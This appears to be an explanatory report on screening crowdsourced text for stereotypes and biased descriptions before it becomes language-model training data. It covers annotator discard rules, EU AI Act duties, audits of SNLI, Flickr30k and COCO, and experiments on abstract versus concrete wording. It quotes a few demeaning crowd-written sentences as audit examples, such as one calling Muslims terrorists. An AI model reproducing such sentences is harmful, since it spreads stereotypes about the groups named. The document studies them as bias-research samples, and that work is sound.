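# Screening crowdsourced text for stereotypes and biased descriptions before it becomes training data

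## How the screening works

Researchers who train language models often need text that doesn't exist yet, such as captions for a particular set of photographs, conversations between invented characters, or pairs of sentences in which the second may or may not follow from the first. One way to get it is to post a task on an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and pay people a few cents for each item they write. A team collects thousands of items this way from people it never meets. Researchers call the result crowdsourced text.

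Some of those items stereotype or demean the people they describe, and a model trained on them may produce more of the same. To try to prevent this, the team has other workers, known as annotators, read the items before training starts and flag any that look stereotyped or demeaning. The team then discards the flagged items. The results depend a good deal on what exactly the team asks the annotators, how many of them read each item, and how many flags it takes to remove an item.

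### How assumptions get into the text

Crowdsourcing is flexible and works at large scale. In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) described it as the prevalent way to build large language datasets. They also wrote that a fairly small pool of workers produces a very large number of examples, and that these workers rely on a few writing strategies to keep up their speed. Liu and colleagues were concerned about variety of language, not social groups, but workers could plausibly take the same shortcuts when describing people. Someone who has to invent a blacksmith, a nurse and a thief in ten minutes will probably use familiar stereotypes.

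The task can lead workers to guess details they weren't given. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To create data for it, a worker typically receives one sentence and writes others to go with it. In an invented example, a worker who receives "A nurse is talking to a patient" and writes "She is explaining the treatment" has added a gender that the first sentence didn't specify.

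Workers also guess when they write captions, though captions leave less room for invention because they can be checked against the photograph. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) examined captions that crowd workers had written in English, Dutch and German, looking for "unwarranted inferences", or claims that go beyond what the picture shows. Dutch and German workers made them throughout, especially about women with infants, whom they often took to be the infants' mothers. For one photograph, workers in all three languages suggested that the woman was the grandmother. One German worker described two airline stewards in trouser suits as lesbians.

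The researchers expected that collecting several captions for each image would reduce the effect of an oddity like the last one, but they left open what to do about the more common guesses. These are arguably the harder problem. If four workers out of five write "mother", the word doesn't look like a mistake, and a reviewer who would have made the same guess has no reason to question it.

### What counts as biased

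Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever (2025), in *Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing*, distinguish stereotypes from prejudice and discrimination. A **stereotype** is a generalized belief about the traits or behaviour of a social group, prejudice is a feeling towards the group, and discrimination is an action that disadvantages it. A stereotype can be negative, positive or both, as in the invented example "Old people are sweet but hopeless with computers."

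That sentence follows a pattern familiar to social psychologists. In one model that Cignarella and colleagues describe, people judge groups on warmth and competence, and they tend to rate older people high on warmth and low on competence. The survey's examples also include flattering beliefs, such as that Asian people are good at maths or that disabled people are always inspirational. Unlike most hate speech, stereotypes often are not openly hostile, so a reader looking for hostility may miss them.

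A **biased description** is wording that portrays a person or group unfairly because of group membership, whether or not it is insulting. For example, a worker might caption a photograph of a woman presenting results to a meeting "A pretty blonde shows some charts to her colleagues." This caption is unfair if the same worker would have written "A manager presents the quarterly results" for a man in the same position, even though the caption makes no general claim about women.

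The remaining distinction is between biases visible in a single instance, such as a sentence, and those visible only across the whole dataset. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) draw it in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, where they sort types of bias by what has to be measured to find them. The dataset-level types include the unequal representation of groups and the tendency of words for one group to appear alongside the same few concepts.

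**Item-level bias** is bias that a reader can see in a single sentence, caption or character description, for example "The princess was too delicate to lift the sword." **Dataset-level bias** shows only across many items. Suppose 100 captions mention a doctor and 95 of them use the word "he". Even a careful annotator who reads them one at a time will find nothing to flag. Görge and colleagues point out that the two types can overlap and interact, so reducing one type of bias may improve or worsen another. Screening is usually done item by item, so it can act directly only on item-level bias.

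### The procedure

Screening arguably begins before any review, with the **instructions to writers**. A team can ask workers not to stereotype, as Facebook researchers did when they collected new character descriptions for LIGHT, a fantasy adventure game in which crowd workers had written all the characters and dialogue. *Queens are Powerful too* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2019) reports that the researchers showed workers sample characters, such as a woman who sets out on ambitious adventures, and told them to avoid descriptions "that could be considered hateful, offensive, or stereotypical". The workers still created three times as many male characters as female ones. This did not necessarily break the instructions, because a worker who invents one more king has not written anything stereotypical, and the imbalance exists only in the total. The researchers dealt with it by counting the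 characters and leaving the male ones from that batch out of the new dataset.

The next step is **review by several annotators**, usually two or three per item, who work separately and spend little time on each one. Liu and colleagues had a language model (GPT-3) write sentence pairs and paid crowd workers 12 cents a pair to check them. The median worker earned $22.72 an hour, which implies about 19 seconds to review each pair, decide how the two sentences were related, and repair them if necessary. To qualify, annotators had to pass a test, which 69 of 300 people did, but it covered the logical relations between sentences and not how to recognize bias. All the annotators were in the United States.

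The wording of the screening question probably matters more than it appears to, because a team can get different answers by asking whether an item is offensive, stereotyped, or unfair to someone. Many readers would not call the invented line "Mei is Chinese, so the maths homework took her five minutes" offensive, because it compliments Mei, but most would probably agree that it is stereotyped. Whether it is unfair depends on whether the reader is thinking of Mei, who gets no credit for working hard, or of a classmate whom others expect to match her.

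In practice, teams have often asked annotators whether text is offensive. *WANLI* gave annotators a "Discard" button for any pair that was "low-quality or offensive in nature" and would take a lot of work to fix. This wording does not mention stereotypes, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may have missed harmful examples, especially ones with subtle biases. Annotators reviewed 118,724 pairs and the team discarded about 9% of them, but because one button covered both problems, that figure doesn't show how many were offensive and how many were only low-quality.

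An older experiment suggests how much the wording of a request can affect the answers. In *Exploring Stereotypes and Biased Data with the Crowd*, Hu and Strout (2018) paid workers five cents to name three stereotypes that might be present in a collection of images. They first asked for stereotypes in general, and the answers were vague, often a single word. In a second version of the form, they asked for a situation that a photograph could show, with a short explanation. The share of answers under three words fell from 16% to 5.4%, and the average time spent on the form doubled from about 188 seconds to 377. Hu and Strout changed several things at once, and the second form had more boxes to fill in, so one cannot attribute the whole improvement to the clearer wording. Their workers were also naming stereotypes from memory rather than spotting them in a text. Still, vague questions probably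 affect annotators too.

Some teams also ask annotators for **category labels and reasons**. In the LIGHT review, annotators who found a description "offensive" or "maybe offensive" had to label it as racist, sexist, classist or other, and explain why. The reasons help the team tell a considered objection from a misclick. The categories are less clearly useful, because they also hint at what to look for. Hu and Strout's first form had a menu with race, gender, class and "Other". They had hoped that "Other" would draw out less obvious suggestions, but the overwhelming majority fell under the three named headings, and they dropped the menu from the second form. An annotator with a similar menu may be slower to notice a stereotype about age, disability or religion.

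The team then needs a **discard rule**, the number of flags that removes an item. The strictest rule removes any item that even one annotator flags. With three annotators, a majority rule requires two flags and a unanimity rule requires all three. Dinan and colleagues removed an item if any of three annotators flagged it, and Liu and colleagues did so if either of two annotators chose to discard it. The discard rule is easy to overlook in a methods section, but it can change the result more than any other part of the procedure, as the example below shows.

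Finally, the team has to **remove everything built on a flagged item**. Crowdsourced datasets are often built in stages. For example, some workers write characters and others then write conversations in those characters' voices, so a stereotype in a description can pass into the dialogue and remain there after the description is deleted. Dinan and colleagues therefore removed the dialogues between flagged characters as well as the characters themselves.

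### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose workers have written 10,000 items, of which 500 are stereotyped and 9,500 are harmless. Three annotators read every item. Each flags a stereotyped item with probability 0.3 and a harmless one, by mistake or out of caution, with probability 0.02. Assume for now that these probabilities don't depend on what the other annotators decide.

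Under the single-flag rule, a stereotyped item stays in the dataset only if all three annotators pass it, which happens with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. The rule therefore removes 65.7% of the 500 stereotyped items, or about 329. A harmless item stays with probability 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.941, so the team loses about 5.9% of the 9,500 harmless items. Under the majority rule, at least two of the three annotators must flag an item. The probability of this is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216 for a stereotyped item and, with 0.02 in place of 0.3 in the same formula, 0.0012 for a harmless one.

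| Discard rule | Stereotyped items caught | Stereotyped items missed | Harmless items discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 329 | 171 | 559 |
| At least two of three | 108 | 392 | 11 |
| All three | about 14 | about 486 | fewer than 1 |

The single-flag rule catches about three times as many stereotyped items as the majority rule, but it also discards about fifty times as many harmless ones. Of the 888 items it discards, 559 are harmless. Each annotator wrongly flags only one harmless item in fifty, but harmless items outnumber stereotyped ones by nineteen to one, so even this low error rate leads the rule to discard more harmless items than stereotyped ones. Screening reduces the stereotyped share of the remaining items from 5% to 1.9% under the single-flag rule, and only to 4% under the majority rule.

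The better rule depends on what the team has to lose. If new items cost a few cents each, 559 wasted ones are a minor expense. The loss is larger when other data is built from the screened items. For example, if each dialogue pairs two characters at random and the team drops every dialogue with a flagged character, discarding 8.9% of the characters removes about 17% of the dialogues. The harmless discards may also fall more heavily on text about some groups than others.

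Hiring more annotators would probably help less than a simple calculation suggests. With nine annotators and the single-flag rule, only about 20 stereotyped items would remain in the data, though about 1,580 harmless ones would be removed. But this calculation assumes that annotators judge items independently, which is unrealistic because real annotators share assumptions with one another and with the people who wrote the text.

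The average flagging rate can stay at 0.3 but vary between items. Suppose 200 of the 500 stereotyped items are blatant, and each annotator flags a blatant item with probability 0.75. The other 300 rest on a belief that all the annotators hold, so nobody flags them. Under the single-flag rule, three annotators now catch about 197 items and miss 303. Nine annotators would still miss at least 300, because adding annotators who share the belief doesn't help catch the items that rest on it.

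The majority rule catches more stereotyped items in this second version than in the first, about 169 instead of 108, because the annotators agree with one another about the blatant ones. Agreement can therefore mean that the annotators all see what is there or that they all miss the same things. The team can't tell which from its records, because they include the items someone flagged but not a count of the stereotyped items everyone missed. To find out, the team has to separately check the items that passed.

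### What the law asks

European Union law will soon require some AI providers to examine their training data for bias. Under the AI Act, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, providers of high-risk AI systems must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The high-risk uses in the Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people's credit.

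The duty was originally due to apply to uses like these from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, the date is now 2 August 2028. A system on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the duty only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

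The duty falls on the provider of the high-risk system, so a research group is not covered merely for publishing a crowdsourced dataset. Article 10 does not prescribe a method or mention annotators, questions or discard rules, and Görge and colleagues complain that practical guidance on finding and reducing bias in text data is lacking. A provider who wanted to rely on screening would have to show that it was an appropriate measure. That depends on how much of the stereotyped and demeaning text annotators catch, what they miss, and whether a model trained on the screened text is less biased than one trained on everything the workers wrote.

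## Audits of finished datasets: what there is to screen out

Researchers can estimate what screening could achieve by checking datasets already in use for material to remove. Several teams have done this with crowdsourced sentence pairs for natural language inference and crowdsourced photo captions. They found some openly demeaning sentences, which most annotators would probably flag. They also found stereotyped patterns that appear only when someone counts words across thousands of harmless-looking sentences.

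### How workers wrote SNLI

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) contains 570,152 pairs of English sentences. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes how about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote it. Each worker received a photograph's caption but not the photograph. Nearly all the captions came from Flickr30k, a collection of about 30,000 photographs that earlier crowd workers had described. Using only the caption and "what you know about the world", the worker wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions suggested "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch", respectively.

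Researchers call the original caption the premise and each new sentence a hypothesis. The labels for hypotheses are entailment (true), neutral (might be true) and contradiction (false). Neutral hypotheses left the most room for the guessing described earlier, because workers had to add something to the caption without seeing the photograph.

Bowman and colleagues gave about a tenth of the pairs to four more annotators each, mostly from a group of about 30 trusted workers. At least three of the five resulting labels matched for 98% of these pairs. But the annotators were asked only to choose the right label, not to judge the content. Five people can agree that a demeaning sentence "might be true" of a photo, so the high agreement doesn't show whether the pairs contain stereotypes.

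The original version of SNLI is still available. The Stanford NLP Group's page, *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*, also links to a spell-checked copy of the test and development sets, but not to a copy screened for stereotypes. *Lost in Inference* (2024) still used SNLI to evaluate large language models, along with MNLI, a later corpus that workers wrote in a similar way from nine sources of written and spoken American English.

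### The 2017 audit

Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017), in *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, looked for stereotypes in the sentences that SNLI's workers wrote in response to captions. They checked which words were unusually common in responses to captions that contained a term for a social group, such as "woman", "old man" or "Asian".

Their measure was **pointwise mutual information** (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

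PMI(a, b) = log₂ [ P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Suppose that, of 10,000 sentences, "woman" appears in 1,000, "cooking" in 100 and both in 40. The probabilities are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.004, so the PMI is log₂(0.004 / (0.1 × 0.01)) = log₂ 4 = 2. If the two words were unrelated, they would share about 10 sentences. They share 40, four times as many, and each doubling adds 1 to the score. Unrelated words score 0, and words that appear together less often than chance would predict score below 0. Rudinger and colleagues applied the same formula to pairs of sentences, counting the two words together only when "woman" was in the caption and "cooking" was in the worker's new sentence.

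PMI favours rare words. A word that appears in only five of the 10,000 sentences, always with "woman", scores log₂ 10, about 3.3. It ranks above "cooking" even though it affects far fewer sentences. Rudinger and colleagues left out combinations that occurred fewer than five times, which only partly solves this problem. They also tested whether the top-ranked associations could be due to chance.

The clearest stereotypes concerned gender. Captions with "woman" or "women" were associated with "hairdresser", "gossip" and "husbands". Among the sentences that might be true, captions with "men" were associated with "engineers" and "thieves". All of these associations passed the statistical test. Some other words that fit the same stereotypes, such as "receptionist" for "woman" and "supervisors" for "men", ranked high but did not pass. Girls were linked to pigtails and ballerinas, and boys to fighting.

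For age, "old woman" was associated with "knits" and "scarf", which fit a recognizable stereotype. "Old man" was associated with "ferret", which doesn't fit one and probably comes from very few photographs. Each Flickr30k photograph has five captions, and each caption prompted at least three new sentences, so one picture of an old man with a ferret could supply fifteen sentences. The statistical test doesn't rule this out because it treats the sentences as independent. The same caution applies to other unusual words on the lists.

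The associations for race and nationality were weaker. "Asian man" was associated with "shrimp", "rice" and "cooks", and the dated term "oriental" was common in sentences about Asian people. For many other groups, the top words were the names of different groups, because workers who needed a false sentence had often just changed the person's race. Rudinger and colleagues warn against concluding that racial, religious and age-based stereotypes are rarer in the corpus, because gender is relatively easy to see in a photograph and captions may mention the other groups too rarely for the method to detect stereotypes about them.

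Gender stereotypes seemed especially strong in the neutral sentences. Rudinger and colleagues suggest that asking workers for something that might be true encourages stereotyping. However, their counts can't fully separate what workers added from what the captions already showed. If Flickr30k has more captions of women in hair salons than of men, workers will write "hairdresser" more often for women even if they add no assumptions.

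Some stereotyped sentences can be recognised without statistics. For a caption about an African American man looking at butchered meat, a worker who had to write something false wrote "A black man is in jail". For one about Muslim worshippers marching towards Mecca, a worker wrote "The Muslims are terrorists" as something that might be true. For one about an adult with red boots and a purse, another worker described a prostitute looking for clients. An annotator looking for demeaning text would probably flag all three. Rudinger and colleagues give six such examples but do not estimate how many the corpus contains, so readers cannot tell from the audit how much of the corpus a screen would have removed.

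A model that only sorts sentence pairs would at least learn from the label that the sentence about jail is false. But a model trained to write new sentences from the same data could still pick up the association between "black man" and "jail".

### What annotators and word counts each miss

The link between "woman" and "cooking" in the invented example is a dataset-level bias, and it may be that none of the 40 sentences is worth flagging on its own. A team that knew about the pattern would have to delete about 34 of the 40 to bring the PMI down to zero. A program that counts words would do this better than annotators.

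Counting doesn't separate stereotypes from ordinary descriptions. "Grandmother" is high on the list for "old woman", for example, so someone has to decide which words matter. Counting also misses anything rare. The sentence that calls Muslims terrorists would be worth removing even if it were the only one of its kind in half a million.

### When language models write the sentences

A team might try to avoid the problem by having a language model write the text, as the WANLI researchers did. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, tested this by recreating part of SNLI with three models from 2023: GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. They gave the models a third of the training captions and almost the same instructions the workers had received, then calculated PMI for words about gender, race and age. They also tried a fourth model, PaLM 2, but dropped it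 because they agreed with too few of its labels.

The human and machine texts contained similar gender stereotypes. In both, words for men appeared with words for work, physical activity and violence, and words for women with words for appearance and leisure. SNLI's workers associated "woman" with "mascara" and "knits", GPT-4 with "oven", "cookies" and "bikini", and Mistral with "sewing" and "baby". For this comparison, Proebsting and Poliak looked at words within the same new sentence and left out any that were already in the caption. The associations are therefore less likely to have been copied from the captions, although a caption can still suggest a word without containing it.

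When captions mentioned women, the words most associated with GPT-4's false sentences included "suits", "business" and "meeting". The model seems to have used business meetings as examples of what the women in the photos were not doing. Each of these sentences is harmless and correctly labelled, so a screen would pass it.

Llama 2 and Mistral associated "woman" with "scientist" in their true sentences, and GPT-4 associated it with "businesswoman" in its neutral ones, which goes against the usual stereotype. The models mentioned race much less often than the workers had, and the words most associated with racial groups were mostly uninformative, such as "is" and "the". A dataset that hardly mentions race will contain few racial stereotypes, but it may also teach a model little about people of different races.

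The machine text was also far more repetitive. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in the training set of about 134,000 pairs generated with GPT-4. A classifier given only the new sentence, without the caption, predicted the label correctly 86% to 96% of the time for the machine texts, compared with 72% for SNLI. Repetition like this could turn one model's tendency into a strong pattern across a whole dataset, whereas the habits of 2,500 workers vary.

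Proebsting and Poliak used a single prompt, and their models are several generations old, so the particular words would probably differ today. Their method also doesn't show whether the models wrote openly demeaning sentences, as some of SNLI's workers had. But if models mostly avoid open insults and still reproduce the associations, replacing workers with models would leave those associations in the data, and they are what annotators are worst at finding.

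### Guesses in photo captions

SNLI's captions, taken from Flickr30K, also had problems. In *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, Van Miltenburg (2016) challenged the assumption that crowd workers describe only what they can see. One photograph shows a blonde woman and a bald man looking at each other. Only one of its five captions describes just that. Two describe the man as the woman's boss, scolding or criticizing her, one describes a manager talking to an employee, and one describes employees of a named company talking about work.

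After looking through part of the collection, van Miltenburg sorted such guesses, or unwarranted inferences, into six types.

| What the worker guesses | Example from Flickr30k |
|---|---|
| Activity | Two people looking at each other are discussing job performance |
| Ethnicity | A dark-skinned person is African-American, wherever the photo was taken |
| Event | People sitting in a gym are watching a game |
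| Goal | A man is fastening his climbing harness to have some fun |
| Relation | Older people with children nearby are the parents |
| Status or occupation | A man in a workshop is a graphics designer |

Many of these guesses are harmless, and some are probably right. An annotator asked to look for stereotypes would have no reason to flag the climbing harness, and couldn't tell that the boss was a guess without seeing the photograph. Reviewing only the text of captions therefore misses some biased descriptions that would be obvious next to the picture.

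Van Miltenburg also described a bias in what workers choose to mention. Among the photographs with "baby" in a caption, 504 showed white babies, 66 Asian babies and 36 black babies. A search found captions mentioning race or skin colour for five of the photographs of white babies (about 1%), three of the Asian babies (5%) and four of the black babies (11%). The last two percentages rest on very few photographs, but the direction is clear. Workers treated white as the default and mentioned race more often when a baby was not white. The bias lies in how rarely they wrote "white", so a caption such as "a black baby" is not faulty in itself.

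The same habit appeared in the Dutch and German captions mentioned earlier. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* compares captions for 1,014 Flickr30k photographs, with five per photograph in each language. Dutch and German workers mentioned that someone was white only to contrast them with a person of another ethnicity in the same picture. English-speaking workers did the same, with only five exceptions. The researchers suggest that white is the unmarked default in countries where most people are white. They cite earlier work in which English-speaking workers called a woman "Asian" and Chinese workers called her "middle-aged". They also suggest that workers may mention ethnicity because they have to write something and the picture offers little else to describe.

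Van Miltenburg did not recommend simply removing biased captions, because the remaining ones might no longer represent how people describe pictures. Whether to screen also depends partly on what the data is for. Data that reflects people's assumptions, for example that "baseball player" usually refers to a man, may help a system interpret what they mean. In a system that writes captions, the same assumptions are more likely to cause harm.

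### From photographs to captions to models

The audits so far examined text but not the output of models trained on it. In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) examined bias in photographs, the captions people wrote for them, and the captions models produced after training. They used COCO, a widely used collection with five human captions for each photograph, and hired workers to label the skin colour and perceived gender of 28,315 people in it, with three workers labelling each person.

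The first skew was in the photographs, so screening the captions could not correct it. People with lighter skin outnumbered people with darker skin by 7.5 to one, and men outnumbered women by two to one. Only 226 of the 15,762 photographs mainly showed a darker-skinned woman.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that the workers who captioned COCO's images used a racial term for 0.54% of people who appeared to be Black and 0.03% of those who appeared to be white, a ratio of 18 to one. Offensive language, including racial slurs, appeared in 0.40% of the captions in the training set, a total of 1,691 instances.

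Zhao and colleagues tested whether people also used different words for similar scenes. They matched each photograph of a darker-skinned person with a similar one of a lighter-skinned person and kept the closest matches, 876 photographs in all. The human captions for lighter-skinned people were slightly more positive, averaging 0.073 against 0.059 on a scale from −1 to 1. A classifier could partly tell the two groups apart from the captions. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, it scored 68.9 using the captions' overall meaning and 61.8 using common words with racial terms removed.

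The appearance in a model's output of a bias from its training data is called **carry-over**. When the output is more skewed than the data, it is **amplification**. Zhao and colleagues trained six captioning models and found some of each, depending on what they measured:

| Measure | Human captions | Captions from the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in positivity (×100) | 1.5 | 0.3 to 1.0 |
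| Telling groups apart by meaning | 68.9 | 52.2 to 56.3 |
| Telling groups apart by common words | 61.8 | 62.8 to 68.0 |

The models' captions were more neutral than people's, and their meaning differed less between the groups. Their choice of common words differed at least as much as people's did, although only one model exceeded the human score by more than the margins of error. Zhao and colleagues conclude that bias appears to be increasing as captioning models improve. The evidence is mixed, since two of the three measures were lower for the models than for people.

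Explicit racial language mostly did not carry over from the human captions to the models' captions. Five of the six models produced no racial terms. The sixth used a racial or cultural term in captions for 14 photographs, ten of which had no such term in their human captions. In one case it described people in a street as "indians", though nothing in the picture supported this. The three newer models also produced some offensive language, but apparently no slurs.

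In *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022) found a similar difference between open insults and subtler bias. Using lists of demeaning words, they estimated that 58 of the human captions in their COCO sample contained one and that none of the captions from a leading model did. The estimates are rough because many words are demeaning in only some of their senses. Counting these words in every sense would raise the estimates to 2,492 human captions and 977 model captions. They think the model used fewer such words because its captions were less varied than people's. But the model was less likely to mention a tie when the main person in the photograph was a woman, even after they accounted for the size and position of objects.

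These results suggest that the wording annotators can most easily catch was also the wording these models were least likely to repeat, so screening it out of COCO might have made little difference to their captions. It would be risky to assume the same of current models, which may reproduce rare phrases more readily, and even one slur in a caption can do harm.

### Stereotypes in models trained on inference data

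For *Analyzing Stereotypes in Generative Text Inference Tasks*, Sotnikova, Cao and colleagues (2021) trained one copy of GPT-2, an early language model, on SNLI and another on MNLI. They added a third model trained on ATOMIC, a collection of everyday inferences. They gave the models neutral sentences about members of 71 social categories, such as "A Cuban person needs help", and asked for a sentence that might follow. The four researchers then judged 1,281 of the results.

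About 28% of the sentences contained a stereotype that the person judging them knew, with little difference between the models. The rate was higher for social class, politics and nationality than for race, gender and religion. It reached 67% for poor people and was under 10% for women. The SNLI audit would suggest almost the reverse, because gender stood out most there. The two studies measured different things. Photo captions also probably seldom mention that someone is poor or a communist, and an audit of associations can't find much about groups that the text rarely names.

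The 28% is uncertain because the judges often disagreed. On a shared set of examples, three of them gave the same answer to the stereotype question only 21.8% of the time. It is also unclear how much of the problem came from the inference data, because GPT-2 had already learned from a large amount of web text and the study did not include a version without the extra training.

Sharma, Dey and Sinha (2021), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Natural Language Inference*, ran a more controlled test without human judges. They gave models a sentence such as "A nurse is sitting on a bench in the park" and asked separately whether it followed that the text referred to a female profession or to a male one. Neither follows, so an unbiased model should treat the two conclusions alike. After training on SNLI, the model BERT gave them probabilities that differed by 43 percentage points on average, compared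 with 24 points after training on MNLI.

Part of this apparent stereotyping may have another cause. The SNLI-trained BERT preferred "male" in 98% of cases for jobs that men dominate, but preferred "female" in only 37% for jobs that women dominate, so it apparently leaned toward "male" whatever the job. Another model, RoBERTa, preferred the stereotyped answer in 83% and 71% of cases respectively, which is closer to what stereotyping would produce. The researchers had also removed "neutral", the correct answer, from the choices. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey of bias tests, warns that tests based on inference may sometimes reflect quirks of the inference data more than social bias.

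Sharma and colleagues then tried **counterfactual data augmentation**, adding copies of training items with the gender words swapped. With SNLI, this reduced BERT's gap from 43 points to 35 but increased RoBERTa's from 27 to 34. They suspect that much of the remaining bias came from the text used to pretrain the models. If so, even a perfect screen of SNLI would not have removed that part of the bias.

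### What an audit cannot show

None of these studies shows whether screening would have helped. An audit can establish that a dataset contains stereotypes, but not which ones annotators would have flagged, and word counts don't show why workers chose their words. To learn whether discarding flagged items makes a model less biased, someone has to compare a model trained with them to one trained without them.

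The share of offensive text in a dataset also doesn't show how much a screen would change it. Removing the 0.40% of COCO captions with offensive language would leave nearly all the ordinary captions whose wording differs by skin colour. But a few deletions can greatly change how a corpus describes a group it seldom mentions. Suppose a corpus has 60 sentences about Muslims and three of them call Muslims terrorists. Deleting those three would remove the whole association, whereas three deletions would barely change how the corpus describes a group it mentions far more often, such as women.

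## Experiments on how crowd workers describe people

Audits of captions can't easily separate workers' assumptions from what the photographs show. Experiments can reduce this problem by using photographs of people who differ in gender or race but in little else. Researchers in Cyprus published two such experiments with crowd workers, in 2018 and 2019. Both drew on research in social psychology about a kind of biased wording that is very hard to spot in a single sentence.

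### Abstract and concrete wording

Suppose a man shoves someone in a queue. A witness who expects violence from men like him may say "He is aggressive", while one who doesn't may say "He pushed someone". The first description is more abstract because it is about the man's character and implies that he would do the same again, whereas the second reports one event.

*An inconclusive study comparing the effect of concrete and abstract descriptions* (Collins and Clément, 2018) defines **linguistic bias** as describing the same behaviour more or less abstractly depending on the person's group. People tend to choose abstract words for behaviour that fits their beliefs about the group and concrete words for behaviour that doesn't. Psychologists usually distinguish four levels of abstraction. The hostile examples below come from *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* (Beukeboom, 2025), and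 the friendly ones from Collins and Clément.

| Wording, from concrete to abstract | Hostile example | Friendly example |
|---|---|---|
| Verb for a visible action | A hits B | John hugs Dawn |
| Verb for a general kind of action | A hurts B | John comforts Dawn |
| Verb for a state of mind | A hates B | John loves Dawn |
| Adjective for a trait | A is aggressive | John is affectionate |

All four sentences about John could accurately describe the same hug, so an annotator who sees only one of them has no reason to flag it. The bias is in the dataset as a whole, which describes some people more abstractly than others. The abstract words can also be flattering. If captions call white bartenders "friendly" and say that black bartenders are "pouring a drink", every caption is polite, but a model trained on them could learn to associate friendliness with white people.

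The effect of this wording on human readers is less clear. *A Preliminary Investigation into Effects of Linguistic Abstraction* describes an experiment in which people wrote about a friend whose behaviour either fit gender stereotypes or went against them. Readers were more likely to attribute the stereotypical behaviour to lasting traits, apparently because the writers had described it more abstractly. But another study found that readers thought a 74-year-old triathlete more athletic when the text said she worked out regularly than when it called her athletic. Collins and Clément ran a modified version of that study with 133 students and found little difference.

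### Bartenders, firefighters and police officers

In *Social Cues, Social Biases*, Otterbacher (2018) tested whether crowd workers show linguistic bias when they describe photographs. She used 12 photographs of bartenders, firefighters and police officers, with one black woman, one black man, one white woman and one white man for each job. Each person was smiling, in uniform and alone. Mechanical Turk workers in the United States earned $1 per description. She analysed 1,260 descriptions by white native English speakers, about half of them women.

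One version of the task also showed three "popular tags" ("smile", "strong" and "clever") beside the photograph. Otterbacher chose the tags herself and used the same three for every photograph. She expected them to strengthen any bias because they hinted at what the description was for, and earlier research had found linguistic bias mainly when people knew that purpose.

She measured abstraction partly by the percentage of strongly subjective words, such as "pretty" or "admire". Three outside analysts also recorded whether each description mentioned the person's character or mood, and whether it contained a judgement. They agreed closely, with kappas of 0.89 and 0.85. One concrete description was "Black female firefighter in her gear holding a hose in her gloved hands". A more abstract one called a bartender friendly, lively and lots of fun to be around.

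The table gives the share of the variation in subjective wording associated with the race or gender of the person photographed, where the effect was statistically significant.

| Photographs | Without popular tags | With popular tags |
|---|---|---|
| Bartenders | Race 6% | Race 6%, gender 6%, the two combined 2% |
| Firefighters | None | Gender 2% |
| Police officers | None | None |

In every case, workers used more subjective words for white people than for black people, or for men than for women. When they saw the tags, they used fewer subjective words for the black woman bartender than for any of the other three bartenders. The odds that they mentioned a bartender's character or mood were about 30% lower for women than for men and 25% lower for black people than for white people. The figures for firefighters were similar.

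If workers had only copied the style of the tags, their descriptions of everyone should have become more subjective by about the same amount. Otterbacher found it striking that the increase was uneven and followed the theory. However, the results matched the theory less closely than this suggests. She had predicted no gender difference for bartenders, because slightly more than half of American bartenders were women, but the difference was largest for them. She had also predicted a difference for police officers but found none. She analysed the two versions of the task separately and did not directly test whether the tags had changed the size of the bias.

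In the tags, white men described other white men more abstractly than everyone else. Otterbacher attributes this to a preference for one's own group. But workers in general used more abstract words for men, and sometimes for white people, so this result could have the same cause as those broader patterns. White women showed no such preference for other white women.

The experiment also used only one photograph for each combination of job, race and gender. If the black woman bartender had a less expressive smile or a duller background, workers may have been responding to that. Still, the experiment gives dataset builders a reason to be careful about showing workers what others have written. Sample items in the instructions might have a similar effect, even if each sample is harmless.

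### Ten tags for each portrait

*How Do We Talk About Other People?* (Otterbacher, Barlas and colleagues, 2019) used far more photographs, and they were far more alike. The 597 portraits came from the Chicago Face Database, in which everyone wears the same grey T-shirt and faces the camera with a neutral expression against a white background. On the platform Figure Eight, 107 workers in India and 116 in the United States each described up to 20 portraits. For each portrait, they had to give ten tags of one or two words for the "image content". Three workers in each country tagged each portrait.

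About half of the sets of ten tags included at least one guess or opinion about the person, such as "happy", "diligent" or "beautiful". The researchers sorted the tags by theme and compared how often each theme came up for each group. The table shows the percentage of sets with at least one tag about race, ethnicity, nationality or religion, and the percentage with at least one opinion, such as "beautiful" or "normal".

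| Person shown | Race, India | Race, US | Opinion, India | Opinion, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian woman | 62% | 62% | 32% | 23% |
| Asian man | 51% | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Black woman | 35% | 40% | 28% | 25% |
| Black man | 44% | 42% | 18% | 16% |
| Latina woman | 29% | 39% | 35% | 25% |
| Latino man | 31% | 31% | 30% | 20% |
| White woman | 30% | 28% | 30% | 27% |
| White man | 29% | 39% | 23% | 21% |

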